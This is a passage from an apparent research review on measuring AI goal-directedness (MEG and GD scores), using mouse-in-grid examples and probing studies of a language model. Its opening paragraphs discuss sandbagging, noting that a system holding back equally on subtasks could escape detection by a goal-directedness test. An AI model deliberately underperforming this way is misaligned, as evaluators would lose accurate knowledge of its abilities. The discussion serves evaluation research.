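Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. They argue that the results support this, because otherwise all the models would have scored as fully goal-directed, or the length of the text would have explained the shortfall. This shows that the models used more of their ability on the subtasks than on the main tasks, but not that they used all of it, so GD is better read as an upper estimate of how much of its ability a system uses. Even that reading fails if the main task draws out more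 of a system's ability than the subtasks do, which they regard as possible.

The problem is more serious if a system deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low GD in a safety test could be a warning of sandbagging. This would work if the system held back only on the main task, but a system that held back equally on the subtasks would get a normal score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system might fail a test whenever failing served its goals. An observer could raise the estimate of the system's abilities by using the best performance that any prompt or further training brings out, but can never be sure that it is the system's best.

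Another approach is to make the test so easy that ability hardly matters. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In one example, a system that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. A slight preference is enough to make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue pot holding $101, but only a strong preference will make it choose the red pot if the blue one holds $200. Any system they test can tell which number is larger, so its mistakes reveal how strong its preference is. They found that propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone.

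Easy tests have the opposite weakness to Blocksworld. A test that takes little effort can't show whether a system would make a large effort, and Everitt and colleagues say that the best signal comes from tasks that need all of a model's ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model a propensity as something a system can have too much of, with success most likely in a middle range. GD has no such middle range, since a system that uses more of its ability towards the goal always scores higher. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since published tests for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement, which are close to what GD measures, but they give no scores for any model. The tests may also need more work, because a language model that rated the items without seeing the propensity range each was designed for gave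 exactly that range for only 30.5% of them.

A system may also leave an ability unused because it is pursuing something else. GD measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly. Similarly, *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) says agents learn so little about their surroundings because developers usually optimise them to complete a task in as few steps as possible. A model trained this way that measures each block once may be accepting a slightly shorter tower to finish sooner. Likewise, the careless mouse might be saving energy. To test this explanation, an observer could make the return depend on the number of steps as well as the height of the tower, and see whether the model's GD goes up.

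## Whether behaviour can show agency

A MEG score depends on the policy, the utility function and the environment. If we change the utility function or the environment, the score may change even though the mouse is the same. This limits what an observer can conclude about the mouse itself, whether the score is high or low.

### Choosing what to measure

The mouse that always goes left has a MEG of 0 for cheese. If the utility function instead gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right, going left is the only optimal policy, and the same mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some utility function over its own actions, so they think we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

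Their remedy is to exclude the system's actions from the variables that the utility function can depend on, though another option would be to penalise complicated utility functions. Excluding the actions helps only if they can't be inferred from the remaining variables. In the small grid, the square where the mouse ends up shows which way it went, so a utility function that rewards the left-hand square gives the same score of 0.69 as before. That score is very weak evidence of agency unless we had a reason to suggest the left-hand square before watching the mouse.

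An observer can also overlook the real goal. Suppose a trained mouse hears a high tone or a low tone equally often, and always goes to the cheese after the high one and to the water after the low one. It reaches the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so its MEG is 0 for cheese and also for water. Its MEG is 0.69 for a utility function that rewards going where the tone directs. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that take instructions: their goal-directedness shows fully only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

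One theorem shows that we can find evidence of a distant goal in a nearer event, as long as all of the system's influence on the distant outcome passes through that event. Suppose a mouse wants to be full tomorrow, but we record only what it eats today. If its moves affect tomorrow's hunger only through what it eats, then its best score for any utility function over eating is at least as high as its best score for any utility function over hunger. The proof turns a utility function over hunger into one over eating by giving each meal the average utility of the hunger that follows it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the maximum-entropy policies are the same too. But we can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants the food itself or only wants not to be hungry.

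In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that questions about exactly what a system wants have no end. For example, does a mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece, does it want to eat the cheese now or later, and would it be satisfied with the legal rights to the cheese? They see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it without definitions too precise to be practical.

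MEG distinguishes two versions of a goal only where they predict different moves. With one piece of cheese in the grid, the goals "reach this cheese" and "reach any cheese" get the same score, and adding a second, nearer piece would distinguish them. A defender can reasonably reply that an observer needs to settle only the questions that matter for the predictions at hand, but this means that no finite set of tests singles out one goal.

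Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. It may be searching hard, but nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so every possible mouse has a MEG of 0. They point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't after cheese. This is a good reason to report each score next to the highest one the environment allows. They are less sure what MEG implies if every path leads into a black hole, because the answer might depend on how we model the mouse's choices. But every policy then has the same expected utility, so MEG is again 0 by definition.

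Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents is harder to answer. They argue that influence diagrams for a single agent leave out how agents influence each other, and that methods for several agents quickly become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Suppose two mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and the first moves away from it. The second has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends partly on what the rival expects it to do. An observer can still score the first mouse by treating the second's policy as part of the environment. But if the second mouse would adapt to whatever the first did, the observer no longer knows what the first mouse's other policies would have achieved, and so can't compute MEG.

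### When circumstances change

MEG measures a system's behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores.

For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two doors. Behind the left door it makes ten more choices between two paths and gets a crumb for each correct one. Behind the right door it also makes ten choices, but there is no food. Two mice would behave identically behind either door, and both would find every crumb behind the left one, but they differ in which door they choose. The mouse that goes left scores 11 × ln 2, or 7.62 nats, which is the maximum. The mouse that goes right gets no crumbs and scores 0.69, or −0.69 in the signed variant. Adding more choices behind the doors would widen the gap between their scores without limit, although their policies would still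 differ in only one decision.

An observer can deal with this by trying several starting points. If we put both mice behind the left door, both score 6.93.

It is more worrying that a goal can predict behaviour well in one environment and badly in another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse can't see it. One time in four, the mouse slips to the opposite side from the one it chose. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

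0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that always goes right to get the cheese is following the only optimal policy, so its MEG for cheese is 0.69. A mouse that always goes right out of habit also has a MEG of 0.69.

### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude accidental success. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

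For the mouse on ice, the test works like this:

1. Change how the environment works, for example by putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this.
2. See whether its policy changes. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left, and a mouse with a habit won't.
3. Make the mouse's choice ineffective, for example by moving it to a random square whatever it does, and then move the cheese again. If the policy no longer responds, the mouse was responding earlier because of what its moves could achieve.
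4. To separate ends from means, cut the link between a variable and its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. Its position therefore mattered only as a means.

The observer can turn the results into an influence diagram without knowing in advance which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents learn of every change, respond to it optimally, and never switch between equally good policies for no reason. The second step alone requires less. A clumsy mouse that went right 80% of the time before the change and left 80% of the time afterwards has clearly adapted, although the proof doesn't cover it.

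On this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If we altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed once training ends. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Language models are harder to classify because their weights are also fixed after training, but they can change their behaviour when told in the prompt that the controls are reversed.

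MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write *Discovering Agents*, list several faults in this method. Someone must first label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning facts about how the environment works rather than events within one trial, and the theory includes no rule for choosing them. Their own example, a mouse that sees the cheese before it moves, has essentially the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, but the method finds an agent only when someone has added the labels. They also object that the method gives a yes-or-no answer although agency seems to come in degrees, that it requires an agent's utility to be a variable already in the model, and that it is theoretical, whereas MEG is straightforward to compute in small problems.

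"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that MEG's main drawback is that it may not generalise beyond the conditions in which it was measured. The paper suggests that computing MEG under interventions might fix this, but leaves that to future work. The mouse on ice shows how this could work. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the other half, and the mouse knows which half it is in. The mouse with the habit now gets the cheese half the time on average, as a random mouse would, so its MEG falls to 0. The mouse that is after the cheese still scores 0.69. We have to score all the trials together, because if we scored the two halves separately, the mouse with the habit would get an unsigned 0.69 in both, since always going right is the worst possible policy when the cheese is usually on the left.

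The same approach works for the rock. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes and only one fits the pipe. If we treated the rock's size as a decision, the rock that fits would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If we tested it on ten pipes that each need a different size, it would fit only one, which is no better than chance, so it would score 0. MEG can therefore show much of what the adaptation test shows, but only if the observer varies the right conditions and the system can detect the changes. The second condition matters because a mouse that hasn't noticed that the cheese has moved will behave just like a mouse acting out of habit.

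### How far past behaviour determines future behaviour

Nobody can test a system in every circumstance, so an observer would like to predict what it will do in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this is possible. They assume that the observer knows the system's utility function, that the system maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even under these generous assumptions, prediction can fail, because two models of the world may match in the old environment but differ in the new one.

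In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Two in five patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and among them A always works and B works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The question is whether the system will still choose A.

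For the 40% of patients who had this blood pressure anyway, A's success rate is 50 percentage points higher, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its overall advantage. The data don't show how the other 60% will respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. A's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if B works for all of them and A for none, to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if A works for all of them and B for none. The system may believe any value in this range, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two thirds of patients had naturally had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A would have been better overall however the other patients responded, and the observer could have been certain that the system would choose A.

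Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the system in several environments can narrow the range of its possible choices. But if the system learns only that part of the environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

The range widens again if we are unsure of the system's goal. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health, and we know only that this measure indicates a healthy patient at least 90% of the time when the official one does. The lower limit on A's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, and we learn nothing from the observations. Even under the original assumptions, an observer can't learn some of the system's beliefs from behaviour alone. One example is whether the system believes that a patient would have fared the same if they had belonged to a different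 group, which is one definition of fairness.

These results cover only what an observer can conclude with certainty, since they allow for every model of the world that fits the data. An observer who knows something about the system's likely beliefs can conclude more, and Bellot and colleagues show that even mild assumptions about cause and effect tighten the limits. But their example shows that knowing a rational system's goal isn't enough to predict its choices. A high MEG score in one environment therefore supports a forecast about another only if we also assume something about what the system believes.

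### A list of moves and a planner

Suppose we build two mechanical mice for the small grid. One has a list with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". The other has a map, works out where each move would take it, and picks the move that leads to the cheese. Both mice have the same policy, which is the only thing about a system that MEG takes into account, so both score 0.69. Many people would say that only the mouse that plans is trying to get the cheese.

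One reply is that we can distinguish the two mice by changing their circumstances. If we reverse the wheels so that each mouse moves the opposite way from the one it chooses, the planner can update its map and adapt, but the list stays the same. The two mice have the same policy only within a narrow range of situations.

Another reply is that some tasks have too many possible situations for a system to store the best move for each. If every square of a 15-by-15 grid can be open or blocked, there are 2²²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, possible layouts. A system that finds its way through new, randomly generated grids must be computing its moves, but the computation may be very simple. A machine that always keeps a wall on its left will get through many mazes without representing the exit, though it will seldom take the shortest route.

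The list is therefore a serious objection to drawing conclusions from a score in one small environment, but a weaker one to relying on behaviour across many. MacDermott and colleagues accept that working out the algorithm a neural network has learned might show which variables it is directed at, and that this answer might hold up better when circumstances change. In 2024 they thought that such research was still at an early stage and that behavioural measures were more practical.

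### Looking inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines the two approaches. The researchers gave a text version of a grid to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model reasoned and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The researchers checked for habits like that of the mouse that always goes right by reflecting, rotating and transposing the grids, and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

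They then added keys to some of the grids.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, so the key is needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, with no key | 75.5% | – |

When there is a locked door, a model that pursues keys for their own sake and a model that pursues only the goal will both pick up the key. Removing the door distinguishes the two hypotheses. The model then usually left the key alone, which suggests that it had mostly picked up the key as a means of reaching the goal. It still picked up the key in the remaining 17% of cases, and the researchers conjecture that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

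In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key, but this figure is hard to interpret. The model chose an optimal move 97.2% of the time, so there were few non-optimal moves, and if the key lay away from the goal, many moves away from the goal would have led towards the key anyway. The grids with two paths are a fairer test, because the model could pass the key without taking a longer route. A model with no preference between the paths would have picked up the key in about half of the runs, and this one picked it up in 67.3%. The difference in success between the grids with and without the key is too small to mean much over about a hundred pairs of runs.

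The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read particular facts from these numbers. One probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the grid's squares, and its best estimates of the model's own position and the goal's were off by less than two squares on average. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy in decoding the grid fell from 75% to 60%, but the model's next move became easier to decode. A probe for upcoming moves predicted the next one correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

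Probes can help distinguish a system with a mistaken belief from a system with no goal, which is a problem for behavioural measures. The researchers worked out the best moves on the map they had read from the model. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map, so they conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

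The support for this is moderate. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a random move would be right on a mistaken map much of the time. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37%. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded map less well (82.5%) than the real grid (about 87%). We would expect the opposite if the model were steering by the map that the probe had read. The researchers suggest that the probe's single best guess hides the model's uncertainty. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but a looser standard would probably do that anyway.

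Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activations of a single layer, at points like those where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the information affects the model's moves.

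A model could have a perfect internal map without trying to reach the goal square. The prompt states where that square is, and a model told to keep away from it would need to represent its position just as well. The probes found something like a belief about where the square is, but the evidence that the model was trying to get there still comes from its moves and the instructions.

Rajcic and Søgaard have more general doubts about looking for goals inside a system, because different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But separately trained networks can store the same solution in different forms, which makes this problem harder than reading the activations of one network. The result is therefore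 only weak evidence against probes trained and used on a single model.

The other doubt is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that searches for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. A perfect probe would then find "yellow", and we would have to look at the mouse's surroundings to learn that the yellow thing was cheese.

### Whether successful prediction is all there is to having a goal

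Instrumentalists, following Dennett, hold that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it reliably improves our predictions, and that no further fact about its insides could show the ascription to be wrong. The rival realist view, which Rajcic and Søgaard trace to Donald Davidson's work on action, is that an agent's reason for acting is a state inside it that causes the action. Someone who holds this view can accept everything MEG measures, but only as fallible evidence of a goal.

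In the small grid, "it wants the cheese" predicts equally well what both mechanical mice do, the list and the planner, so an instrumentalist who considers only that grid has no reason to ascribe the goal to one and not the other. A realist will say that the planner wants the cheese and the list only behaves as if it did. Once we reverse the wheels, the hypothesis no longer predicts what the list does, and the instrumentalist will also distinguish the two mice. The disagreement therefore matters less as the tests become more varied. It remains in full only for an imaginary list that covers every possible circumstance, or for a goal that would not affect behaviour in any circumstance, which only a realist can believe in.

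Rajcic and Søgaard think that instrumentalists can't claim their measurements are objective. Several interpretations of a system may predict it equally well, each in its own context, so a score measures only how well the system fits the framework used to model it. There is some tension of this kind in MacDermott and colleagues' paper on MEG. They base the measure on Dennett, but they seem to treat goal-directedness as something beyond the predictions when they warn that a lack of evidence for it needn't mean that it is absent. An instrumentalist could answer that the warning concerns variables and circumstances that nobody has examined yet.

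The argument does not establish that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Once the utility function, the variables and the environment are fixed, anyone who computes MEG correctly will get the same number. It is a fact that the cheese hypothesis predicts the 80% mouse's moves 0.19 nats better than chance in the small grid. The choice of that hypothesis and that grid depends on the observer, so it would be a mistake to leave them out and say only that the mouse is goal-directed to degree 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard are close to this position. They don't consider the measures misguided, and they would accept them as tools if users stated the assumptions and kept to suitable settings. They prefer to watch how agents behave together in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without ascribing goals, though they admit that a simulation becomes outdated as people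 find new uses for the agents.

Realists also face a difficulty, because they must say what kind of inner state counts as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of real mice track how far the animal has got through a task. They conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A realist could answer that any inner state that directs the behaviour is a goal, whatever its form. To show that a mouse had such a state, an experimenter would have to alter it and see the mouse pursue something else.
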